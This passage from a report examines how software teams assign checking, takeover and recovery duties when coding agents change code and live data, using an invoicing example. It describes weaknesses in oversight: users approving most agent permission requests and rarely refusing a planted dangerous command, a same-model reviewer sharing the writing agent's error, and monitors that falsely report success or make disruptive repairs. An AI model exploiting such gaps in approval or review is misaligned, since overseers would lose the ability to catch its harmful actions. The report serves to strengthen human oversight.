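The second rating depends on how the developer words the request. "Move the rounding to the end of the calculation" is Level 2 because it is a planned change. Pasting in the customer's complaint and asking the agent to find and fix the cause is Level 3, even though the agent and the resulting code could be the same in both cases. Level 4 for the user's role is compatible with L3 in LACG, because a user can stay out of the work and still be the one who takes over when it fails.

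If the same agent now has permission to correct the 40,000 customer balances, most of the ratings stay the same, as with LACG, because the developer is still an approver and the agent still has no authority over the rules. Only the rating on the scale by Khan and K S might change, since acting on a live service resembles the unattended delivery of their L4. Kang's tier also stays at 2, but one of the four answers behind it changes from "reversible" to "irreversible", and the shop would learn more from that answer than from the tier.

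### One number for several functions

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued about such scales for decades. Melegati and Guerra reproduce an influential ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. At level 1, a person makes and carries out every decision. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10, the computer acts on its own and decides whether to tell the person.

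*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale, which Sheridan helped invent, with a separate scale for each of four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

A single level for a coding agent can hide these differences. One agent might search the code, diagnose the rounding fault and edit the files, but leave the choice between two fixes to the developer. Another might choose the fix itself and leave the developer to type it in. Both share the work with the developer, but the second could choose a rule that the product owner never wanted. Checking also needs a separate entry, because an agent that plans and writes everything may leave all the verification to a person, or may also write the tests the team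 uses to judge its work.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels, according to Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The passage they quote describes a mission as a set of functions that change as it proceeds, often with several running at once, and says each function can be divided differently between human and computer at a given moment. The board still wanted the military to use autonomy more aggressively, as FAS reported in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

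Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings, and a single level combines them. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their engineers allowed, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. A coding agent with permission to merge code despite a poor record on that codebase has more freedom than ability. Neither case is clearly "higher" than the other, so they don't fit naturally on a single ordered scale.

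Osmani (2026) raises a newer version of this objection in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. He argues that popular scales for AI coding mix up how much one agent may do by itself with how many agents a person can coordinate. Running twelve agents that each wait for approval is quite different from leaving a single agent alone overnight.

### Ladders and joint work

Numbered levels also make it seem that teams should aim for higher ones. SAE International rejects this reading of its driving levels, and Feng and colleagues write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". Software scales often encourage this reading, however. *Agentic Software Engineering* describes its levels as a trajectory toward autonomous engineering, and Melegati and Guerra call their Level 5 the final stage of an evolution. Osmani calls the result "autonomy as status", where teams treat a high level as proof of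 capability and give agents more freedom than their checks can support. He would allow more autonomy for rewriting a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to reverse the changes than for automating documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

This objection is to how people use levels, and a careful team can avoid the mistake. The objection about joint work is more fundamental. For Bradshaw and colleagues, levels describe how to divide a task, but much of the difficulty is in doing it together. For example, when the developer and the agent investigate the altered balances on refunded orders, the agent might list the affected accounts, the developer might notice that they all have partial refunds, and the agent might search again with that clue. It would be pointless to ask which of them "executed" the investigation. It matters more whether the developer can see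 what the agent is doing, predict its next step and redirect it. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that even very capable automation can be hard to work with if it does not communicate what it is doing and what it will do next.

Giving each function its own level may not solve this. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in practice. Much of this literature concerns military vehicles, spacecraft and other physical systems, so it does not show how badly levels mislead software teams. But it gives little reason to expect that a better-designed scale would capture the whole collaboration.

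The objection also applies to assigning verification, fallback and recovery duties, because that is another way of dividing work. A developer will not learn from a list of duties how to work with an agent to investigate a fault. But Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people are held responsible for the consequences, however closely they work with agents. The list therefore has the narrower purpose of making sure somebody knows, before the work starts, that they will have to repair the altered balances.

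### What a level is still good for

Defenders of levels can reply that people don't have time to read a full description of every tool. Melegati and Guerra explain that categories let people remember the features of a few classes instead of many individual cases, and infer something about a new case from its class. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies this idea by adopting the five user roles and calling for stricter controls as autonomy rises, a rule that would be hard to write without levels.

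Some newer scales also state the separate factors behind each level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives its levels from four dimensions of authority. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* attaches conditions to its levels. At Level 3, a system may carry out only acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and must refer anything outside its domain to people. Osmani keeps six levels despite his criticism, but wants each run to start with a written contract covering the goal, scope, permissions, stopping condition, evidence, budget and who gets involved if something goes wrong.

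The reply is convincing as long as readers infer only what the level was designed to convey. In LACG, "L3" means that a person takes over when the agent fails, but it doesn't indicate whether that person is able to, so the level should appear with the task, the conditions and the duties.

### When to use a level and when to list the duties

A level is enough for a first comparison of tools, or for work that one person can check, finish or throw away before it affects anybody else. The rounding fix on its branch is close to the second case. The description "L3, tested invoicing code, on a branch, developer takes over" gives the team most of the information it needs, because the fix still has to go through the usual review before it reaches customers.

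A team should describe the duties one by one if any of these is true:

- The agent can change a live service or data that restoring the old code would not repair.
- Checking, taking over and repairing fall to different people.
- The agent can approve changes or alter the rules for approving them.
- The work will continue when the person who started it is not available.

The balance correction meets all of these conditions except the third. For that job, the shop should name a person or an automated process for each of the three duties, and record the information and access each needs and how quickly each must act. It can still label the record "L3". If the shop assigns recovery to the on-call engineer, who cannot change customer records, it has to grant that access or choose somebody else before the script runs.

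## Assigning the duty to check AI-written changes

The shop already has a reviewer who must approve each pull request, but that leaves much of the verification duty unassigned, including the check on the balance script. To assign the duty, a team has to answer five questions in order:

1. What must be true of the change?
2. What evidence would show it?
3. Who produces that evidence?
4. Who judges it?
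5. What stays blocked until that person decides?

The customer complained about paying a cent too much, but rounding each item separately can also make the tax too low. Three items at €0.96 each carry €0.192 of tax. The old code rounds each amount to €0.19 and charges €0.57, while the correct method adds them first and rounds €0.576 to €0.58. The fix will therefore raise some invoices by a cent. The product owner has to decide whether the script should also collect the missing cents from past customers, since nobody can settle that by reading code. That decision should preferably come before the agent starts, because an agent told only to "correct the balances" might collect them.

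Starting with the claim, before looking at the evidence, makes it easier to see what the tests don't cover. Teams usually have some evidence already, such as a passing test run, and may be tempted to treat it as proof of whatever they need to know.

An agent can produce much of the evidence about a change by writing tests, running them and listing the affected accounts. Judging that evidence is a separate job, and the reviewer who does it must be able to recognize a wrong answer and have the authority to refuse the change. A gate holds the work until the reviewer decides. The invoicing job needs one gate before the merge and another before the script runs, because a reviewer who approves the code has not yet decided whether to run it on customers' balances.

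### What each method can miss

Teams have several ways to check a change, and each can miss something that matters to the shop.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss in the invoicing job |
|---|---|---|
| Full human review, where a person reads every changed line | Whether the code follows the rule and fits the rest of the program | Which balances the script will alter, because that depends on the data |
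| Automated tests | Whether the code gives the expected result for chosen inputs | Any kind of invoice that nobody thought to include |
| A separate reviewing agent | Common errors and inconsistencies across many files | A misunderstanding it shares with the agent that wrote the code |
| Inspection in staging, a private copy of the system | Whether an invoice looks right to someone who knows how it should look | Mistakes on refunded orders, if the copy contains none |
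| Risk-based review, where possible harm determines the amount of checking | Which changes deserve the most attention | A dangerous change that someone has labeled routine |

Full human review covers the widest range of faults, but plausible code can get past a careful reader. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the relevant question, 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Forty percent of respondents thought this had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, while 26% thought it had become rarer. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people normally view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging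 the fix.

Reading code also teaches the reviewer about the system. Another interviewee had built a reviewing agent but hesitated to let it run unattended, because reviewing was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

Risk-based review applies the other methods according to the risk of each change. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests basing the amount of review on what happens if the code breaks, how long it will last and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype with no users could rely mostly on tests, while a payment system needs much more review. However, someone must classify a change before anyone has examined it closely, and its length is a poor guide to its risk, since the script that alters 40,000 balances might be only thirty lines long.

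### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

Suppose the shop subtracts discounts before calculating tax, but the agent assumes it subtracts them afterward. The agent's tests for discounted invoices will expect the wrong amounts, so its code will pass them. If the shop asks a second copy of the same model to review the change, that copy may make the same assumption and approve it.

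Some developers expect this problem. A respondent to the survey by Dorner and colleagues doubted that AI could both write and review code, since "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". That is a prediction, but there is more direct evidence about tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites research showing that tests can be much less accurate and find fewer bugs when the model writing them has seen incorrect code.

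Starting the AI reviewer in a fresh session helps somewhat, because the reviewer does not see the conversation in which the first agent justified its choices. A model from another company may also miss different errors. But if both models receive the same mistaken request, both may approve code that follows it. It is safer to get the expected results from a source other than the agent. If the product owner works out five invoices by hand before seeing the agent's code, the agent can still write the tests, but the expected results come from the product owner.

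Reviewing agents can still be useful. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Respondents were judging their own work, so these figures don't measure how many faults the agents found or missed.

### How much review a team can afford

A hypothetical team has 16 hours a day for code review, and its reviewers need 20 minutes for each pull request. Reviewing 40 pull requests a day takes 13.3 hours. If coding agents double the number to 80, the team needs 26.7 hours.

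The reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each of the 80 pull requests, or spend the full 20 minutes on 48 and leave 32 without human review. Shorter reviews make sense if they find nearly all the faults that 20-minute reviews would. Leaving some pull requests unread makes sense if the team can reliably pick out 32 that would do little harm. If neither is true, the team has to add almost 11 hours of reviewing a day or accept fewer pull requests.

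*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

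Average output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company's reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
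| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company therefore both left more changes without human review and approved a larger share of the rest without comment. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the pattern suggests that detailed review had reached a limit. The share of pull requests with human comments almost halved while the total tripled, so the number with comments grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. He and colleagues likewise found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

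The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes from the same author. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. For example, correcting the shop's damaged balances would mean editing customer records, so the fault might never appear as a reversed pull request.

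Automated review did not clearly relieve the pressure on reviewers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Those who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to seek help from AI. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

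A team should also find out whose changes go unreviewed before writing a rule for all AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations and found that people usually reviewed a smaller share of those written with AI than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors may account for much of it. If so, limiting each person's open pull requests might help more than a general rule about AI.

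### Checking the right thing

More time helps only if reviewers spend it on checks that could reveal the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants often missed planted faults while feeling confident, also recorded how they checked the code. Each of the 36 participants had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, contained a silent fault in two and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. The researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functionality.

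In 65 of the 71 attempts with a silent fault, participants did more than rely on the checks. In 23 attempts the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 attempts they examined a risk connected to the task's requirements, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that exposed the fault. Participants misread that evidence in five cases and recognized the fault in the other 30, of which they fixed 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways.

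This suggests that "review this carefully" is a weak instruction. "Test an invoice that the shop has partly refunded" is much better because the reviewer then knows where the code might go wrong. Someone also has to understand the result. The seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success, so a team should choose a judge who knows the code or the business, not whoever uses agents most.

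Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who find a fault also need time to fix it, so this gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the faults they missed. Results from short exercises also don't show whether 12 minutes is enough for the hypothetical team to check a pull request.

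A recent failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. Still, a team would be unwise to rely on a past incident to keep its reviewers careful.

### Approving an action

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or read a file. These actions can cause harm that doesn't show up in the finished code. An agent might delete a table of customer records while preparing a pull request that has nothing wrong with it.

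Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested whether people who review code carefully are equally careful about approving an agent's actions. They recruited users of coding agents through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, duplicate, very fast or otherwise suspicious. The survey asked how carefully respondents reviewed generated code and how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading passwords or other secrets, and changing the configuration of live systems.

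Respondents who reviewed code carefully did not always review actions carefully before approving them. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make respondents more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and get more approval requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to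 review requests less closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without close review. Having something concrete to look at might make people approve more carefully, but it could also be that careful people inspect diffs and review actions closely. All of these figures are self-reported, and approving without close review may be harmless if the agent is working on a disposable copy.

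The shop should therefore require separate approvals for the balance script's code and for running it. The reviewer can approve the code in the pull request. Approving a run means checking which version will run, on which database and with what settings. If the agent asks the developer for permission at the end of a long day, the developer may recognize the script's name and click yes, so the agent should send the request to the database administrator, who can check all three.

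### Reviewability debt

A pull request can take a lot of work to check even when its code is correct. Suppose an agent submits a change titled "Improve invoice calculation" that passes every test but also rewrites the discount function, and the developer who started the agent can't explain why. The reviewer has to work out what the change is for, whether the discount rewrite is intentional and who will maintain it.

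*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines reviewability debt as the burden passed to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unresolved. Reviewers then face extra checks, repeated questions and delays. AI makes this debt easier to create because a neat description and a full set of tests no longer show that anyone understood the change. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of those who answered the relevant question said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, while 26% said it had become less common.

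Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience from 31 countries. They recruited them through LinkedIn and from open-source projects, including some with known AI contributions. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation once the automated checks had passed, first for changes written by people and then for changes written by AI.

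| Kind of change | Willing if a person wrote it | Willing if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Adding tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Willingness fell most for restructuring, where the author claims that the code still behaves the same and the tests may not cover enough to prove it. The fall may be exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned further *human* explanation. People may also act differently from how they say they would when their queue is full.

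Most respondents already set conditions for reviewing AI-written changes. Two thirds (66.5%) want the tests to pass first, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. When asked what rules their teams should adopt, many proposed requiring evidence suited to the type of change. For a database change, this could include a trial run and instructions for undoing it. Others proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open, or sending sensitive changes to someone who knows that part of the system.

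These conditions return some of the work of checking to whoever started the agent. At the shop, the developer should have to explain every part of the change, remove anything unrelated and address the reviewing agent's findings before asking a colleague to look at it. A contributor who can't yet do this should be told what is missing and allowed to try again. Otherwise the rule would shut out newcomers as well as careless contributors.

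### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

The operator of a production healthcare platform had no formal training in software engineering and could not rely on reading code. She used coding agents to build the platform, which she could not have written herself. It helped a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled backups, audits and access control. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* reconstructs what happened from two interviews with her and six months of project records.

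She described a feature, then approved or revised the agent's plan. After the agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran and a separate agent reviewed the change without seeing the earlier conversation. The change then went to a private staging system, where she tried it herself. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the coding agents had no access to live data. She could also ask fresh agents to audit wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies and compared their independent answers.

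She had delegated the writing and most of the technical checking, but kept the decision about what went live. Staging worked well for checking things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but she could not use it to tell whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. For those she depended on other software, which turned out to be unreliable too.

Several monitors were supposed to confirm that the backups worked, but they checked only that certain steps had happened, not that they had produced a usable backup. A backup file can arrive on time and still be empty or damaged, so such a monitor can report success every night, and nobody may notice the problem until they need the file.

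One audit stopped running and did not report a failure. An operator may receive no message whether an audit finds no problems or never starts.

A third problem was that a report calculated the pass rate using only the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. If 100 checks should run, 90 pass and 10 return no result, the report would divide 90 by 90 and show 100%, even though only 90 of the 100 checks are known to have passed.

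The most serious incident involved a monitor that could act on its own diagnoses. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operations. If the monitor could only have sent alerts, the same error would have taken up some of the operator's time without interfering with the work.

When the operator confirmed a failure, she had the agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. She also had the failure recreated to make sure the new test caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she explained. The researchers later found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items in outside security guidance, though this does not show that the platform was secure.

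The study examined one platform, and the operator helped design the arrangement being studied. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether her workflow produced fewer defects than ordinary review would have. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. The incidents are still useful because each shows a specific way that a reassuring result can be wrong.

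### Five tests for a trustworthy check

The four failures each suggest a question to ask about any check, and the operator's habit of recreating faults suggests a fifth.

- Does it look at the outcome itself? To check a backup, restore it and open a record. To check the balance script, compare balances before and after, because a message saying "completed" shows only that the script reached its last line.
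- Is there proof that it ran? The check should leave a dated record of what it examined, and someone should get an alert if that record does not arrive.
- Do missing results stay visible? The team should fix the expected total in advance, so that 39,200 results out of 40,000 cannot pass for a complete set.
- What can it do when it is wrong? A new check should usually be able to block work or call a person, but not make repairs until it has earned that permission.
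- Does it fail when the fault is present? The shop can put the old rounding code back temporarily and confirm that the €0.59 test fails.

A check can pass all five tests and still enforce the wrong rule, if that is the rule the product owner supplied.

### Who checks the invoicing job

The shop can now assign the duty to check these changes. The rounding code needs approval before it is merged, and the script needs separate approval before it runs on live balances.

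| What must be true | Evidence | Who produces it | Who judges it | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tax follows the agreed rule | Tests based on invoices the product owner worked out by hand | The agent writes the tests and the developer checks that they match | Reviewer | Merging the rounding code |
| Nothing else on an invoice changes | A list of every difference between the old and new code on a copy of last month's invoices | Developer, using the agent | Reviewer | Merging the rounding code |
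| The script changes the right balances by the right amounts | A trial run on a copy of the database, showing each balance before and after with the invoices behind it | Database administrator | Product owner, with the accounts department | Running the script on live data |
| No account is missing or added by mistake | A count of changed, unchanged and failed accounts, from a query the agent did not write | Database administrator | Developer | Running the script on live data |
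| The approved script will run on the right database | The exact command, settings and script version | Developer | Database administrator | Running the script on live data |

The invoices calculated by hand should include the one for three items at €0.99, the one for three at €0.96, one with a discount and one with a refund. The reviewing agent can look for more cases before the human reviewer starts, but it cannot approve the change. The shop should keep a record of each approval in case it later needs to show who decided what.

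The product owner does not need to read code for this, but cannot read all 40,000 rows. A random sample could miss the errors. If the script gets 400 balances wrong, or 1% of the total, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sample of 300 raises this to about 95%, but that is a lot of reading and still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of missing the problem.

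Sorting the accounts by what might go wrong is better. The accounts department could list the unusual cases, such as discounts, full refunds and partial refunds, and the product owner could examine 20 accounts from each group along with the largest changes. If the script mishandles every refunded order, the error will appear in the first few refunded accounts. The shop could have found the altered balances this way before the script ran, instead of three weeks later. This method depends on someone thinking of refunds, so the accounts department should help choose the groups.

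The assignment should name each person as well as their role, and set aside time for the work. The reviewer may need 20 minutes for the rounding code, while the product owner may need an hour or more for the balances. If the product owner is away, the shop should delay the script, since it can correct those balances just as well the following week.

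## Assigning the duty to take over when the agent cannot continue

The balance script could pass every check and still stop at account 15,000. A trial run on a copy of the database does not reproduce everything that can happen on the live one. A customer's order may lock a record the script needs, or the connection may drop. Somebody then has to finish the work or bring it to a safe stop, and the shop has not yet named that person.

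### The steps of a handover

A handover starts when someone or something detects that the agent has failed or left its approved conditions. Detection is easy when a test fails or a program crashes. Without such a mechanical check, failure is "silent rather than loud", according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) lists silent failures among the problems that persist across generations of models. A team therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on the agent detecting the problem, such as a time limit, an attempt to edit a file outside the approved folder, or a count of changed accounts that differs from the forecast.

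*IACDM* (2026), a proposed method for AI-assisted development, includes a trigger for stopping an agent that keeps failing without finding out why. A counter rises each time the tests fail and resets to zero when they pass or when a diagnosis naming the cause is recorded. Once the count passes a small threshold, the system blocks the next run. The threshold is not based on data, and even a wrong diagnosis would presumably reset the counter. But the trigger does stop an agent that might otherwise keep trying indefinitely because each new attempt looks plausible.

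The next step is to prevent further effects. Closing the agent's session may not be enough, since scripts it started on the database server and jobs it placed in a queue can keep running. Whoever stops the work has to end them, withdraw the agent's credentials and confirm that nothing is still changing.

The alert should then go to a named person, and to a substitute if that person does not acknowledge it in time. If it goes to the whole team, everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. VirtusLab's *H.3.4 Degraded Workflow*, draft notes from a software consultancy, recommends keeping the list of owners accessible even when the normal build or review system has failed, limiting emergency permissions, and preserving anything that may contain evidence of what went wrong.

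The person taking over needs to know what the agent was trying to do, what it finished, what is half done, what it has already tried, and which actions would now be dangerous. For the balance script, the most important warning is not to restart from the first account. The agent can draft a note covering all this, but the list of corrected accounts should come from the database, because an agent that has failed may also be wrong about how far it got.

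Finally, the developer decides whether to resume the work or abandon it. To resume it, the developer may only need to correct a misunderstanding and restart the agent, rather than write the code by hand. Abandoning a branch is easy, but abandoning a half-finished data change means undoing it, which may be harder than finishing it.

### Where the work can safely stop

The available minimal risk conditions depend on what the agent was doing.

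| Work in progress | Minimal risk condition | What can make stopping unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| An unmerged edit | The branch stays unmerged and the live service stays as it was | Customers urgently need the fix, or the agent also acted outside the branch |
| A half-finished data change | The database discards the unfinished part, and an exact record shows what has changed | Nobody knows which records changed, or other programs are already using them |
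| An action on a live system | The previous version is running again, or a reduced service is | The previous version no longer exists, or cannot use data written since the change |

Preparing for someone to take over an unmerged edit mostly means saving work at sensible points. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility* advises teams to save after each coherent unit of work, instead of after each edited file, and after every step that passes its checks. The person taking over can then return to a version that worked instead of sorting out six half-edited files.

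A half-finished data change can also wait if the shop has kept a good log of each batch of corrections. Customers whose balances are still uncorrected are then no worse off than they were the day before.

Live systems are harder because reversing the code may not reverse its effects. Zof AI, a software vendor, describes a shopping-cart update that changes the structure of the database. If the payment system has already written data in the new structure, restoring the old code leaves order records that no longer connect to anything. Kang allows for such cases by rating changes as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. In Kang's fictional bank, rewriting a rule that screens for money laundering is only partly reversible, presumably because the bank can restore the old rule but cannot recall payments that the new one let through.

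Stopping can itself be dangerous. For example, if an agent replaces a server by deleting the old one and then building the new one, stopping between the two steps leaves no server. It would be safer to build the new server first, move customers to it, and delete the old one only after a person has confirmed that everything works.

SAE International illustrates a similar difference in driving. When the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car may stop in its lane. In its Level 4 example, the system reaches a minimal risk condition even after a complete power failure. Killing a script because nobody answered the alert is like stopping in the lane, which may be better than letting it run but does not yet make the work safe.

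### Whether the named person can take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise automatic systems can struggle to take over from them. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which includes the hardest cases. Operators who seldom control the process by hand lose the skill. They also understand its current state less well, because people build that understanding by making decisions about the process, and rebuilding it takes time. When they have to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

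Critics of Level 3 driving make a similar argument about drivers who have stopped watching the road and must suddenly take over, often because the traffic has become too complex for the system to handle. *Agentic Software Engineering* compares agents such as Devin, Claude Code and Codex to Level 3 cars.

A coding agent fixes the easy test failures and leaves the developer with the ones it could not fix, in code the developer may never have read. Of the four early adopters whose writings Ververs and colleagues analyzed, only Mitchell Hashimoto wrote explicitly about building and maintaining his own understanding of the code. One of his methods is to add documentation, partly because writing it reinforces what he knows. The others may do similar things without writing about them.

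Even a well-prepared person can be given too many handovers to manage. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* therefore requires an organization at its Level 3 to have enough supervisory capacity to handle the cases its systems refer to people. If a team starts 30 agent tasks a day, one in five needs a handover and each handover takes 90 minutes, handovers will take up nine hours of staff time a day.

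### Continuing the work without the agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could extend code that an agent had helped them write. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly gave each student either a coding agent that edited the files directly or a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only short, general examples. The instructions did not mention that a test of understanding would follow.

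The students had up to 50 minutes to build the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and another way to win. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this part, so the students who had started with an agent still had some AI help but now had to write code themselves.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap conventionally considered large. On the extension, they did not score much higher than the chatbot group, and they scored lower after adjustment for the quality of the first version. Balepur and colleagues explain that agent users began the extension with better code but understood it less, and that these effects roughly offset.

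When students used the agent for the first version of the game, novices submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. A manager who chooses a fallback person based on work done with an agent could therefore easily pick someone who cannot continue without it.

Careful review may help somewhat. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. However, the groups were very small, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Their average was still below that of the chatbot group.

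The participants were students working on one small website, with an older model (GPT-4.1) and an interface they had not chosen. A professional who takes over can usually start another agent, so the extension was a stricter test than many real handovers. But another agent is of limited use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong with the first. Real handovers can also be harder, because the students had worked on the code within the previous hour or so. Someone who knows they may have to take over might read the code more carefully than these students did, which is a good reason to name that person before the work starts.

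### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between a request and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when necessary.

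That is more encouraging than a fall in both approvals and interruptions would have been, but people can interrupt without taking over. In 32% of cases, they interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In only 7% did they want to do the next step themselves. The figures also don't show how often someone should have interrupted but didn't.

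Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it returns some decisions to people without being told to. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped and why users interrupted it.

A later, more worrying study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

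Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used this classifier by default instead of asking the user about each action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Like Bainbridge's operators, the user then has to take over when the agent is already having trouble, after making few of the earlier decisions. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and the testers risked less by approving actions because they were not working on their own projects. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

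### How much time software allows

Defenders of human fallback can reply that software rarely needs a response within seconds. A developer who finds an unfinished branch in the morning can read the log, run the tests and ask a colleague before doing anything. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled appeared to be irreversible. This is a good reply for most work on a branch, although a single long session can contain hundreds of actions, some of which may be irreversible.

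The reply fails when people depend on the system while it is broken. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a six-hour failure on Amazon's retail website that prevented shoppers from checking out. AI's role is disputed. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, while Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Whatever the cause, the people repairing the site could not postpone the work until the next day.

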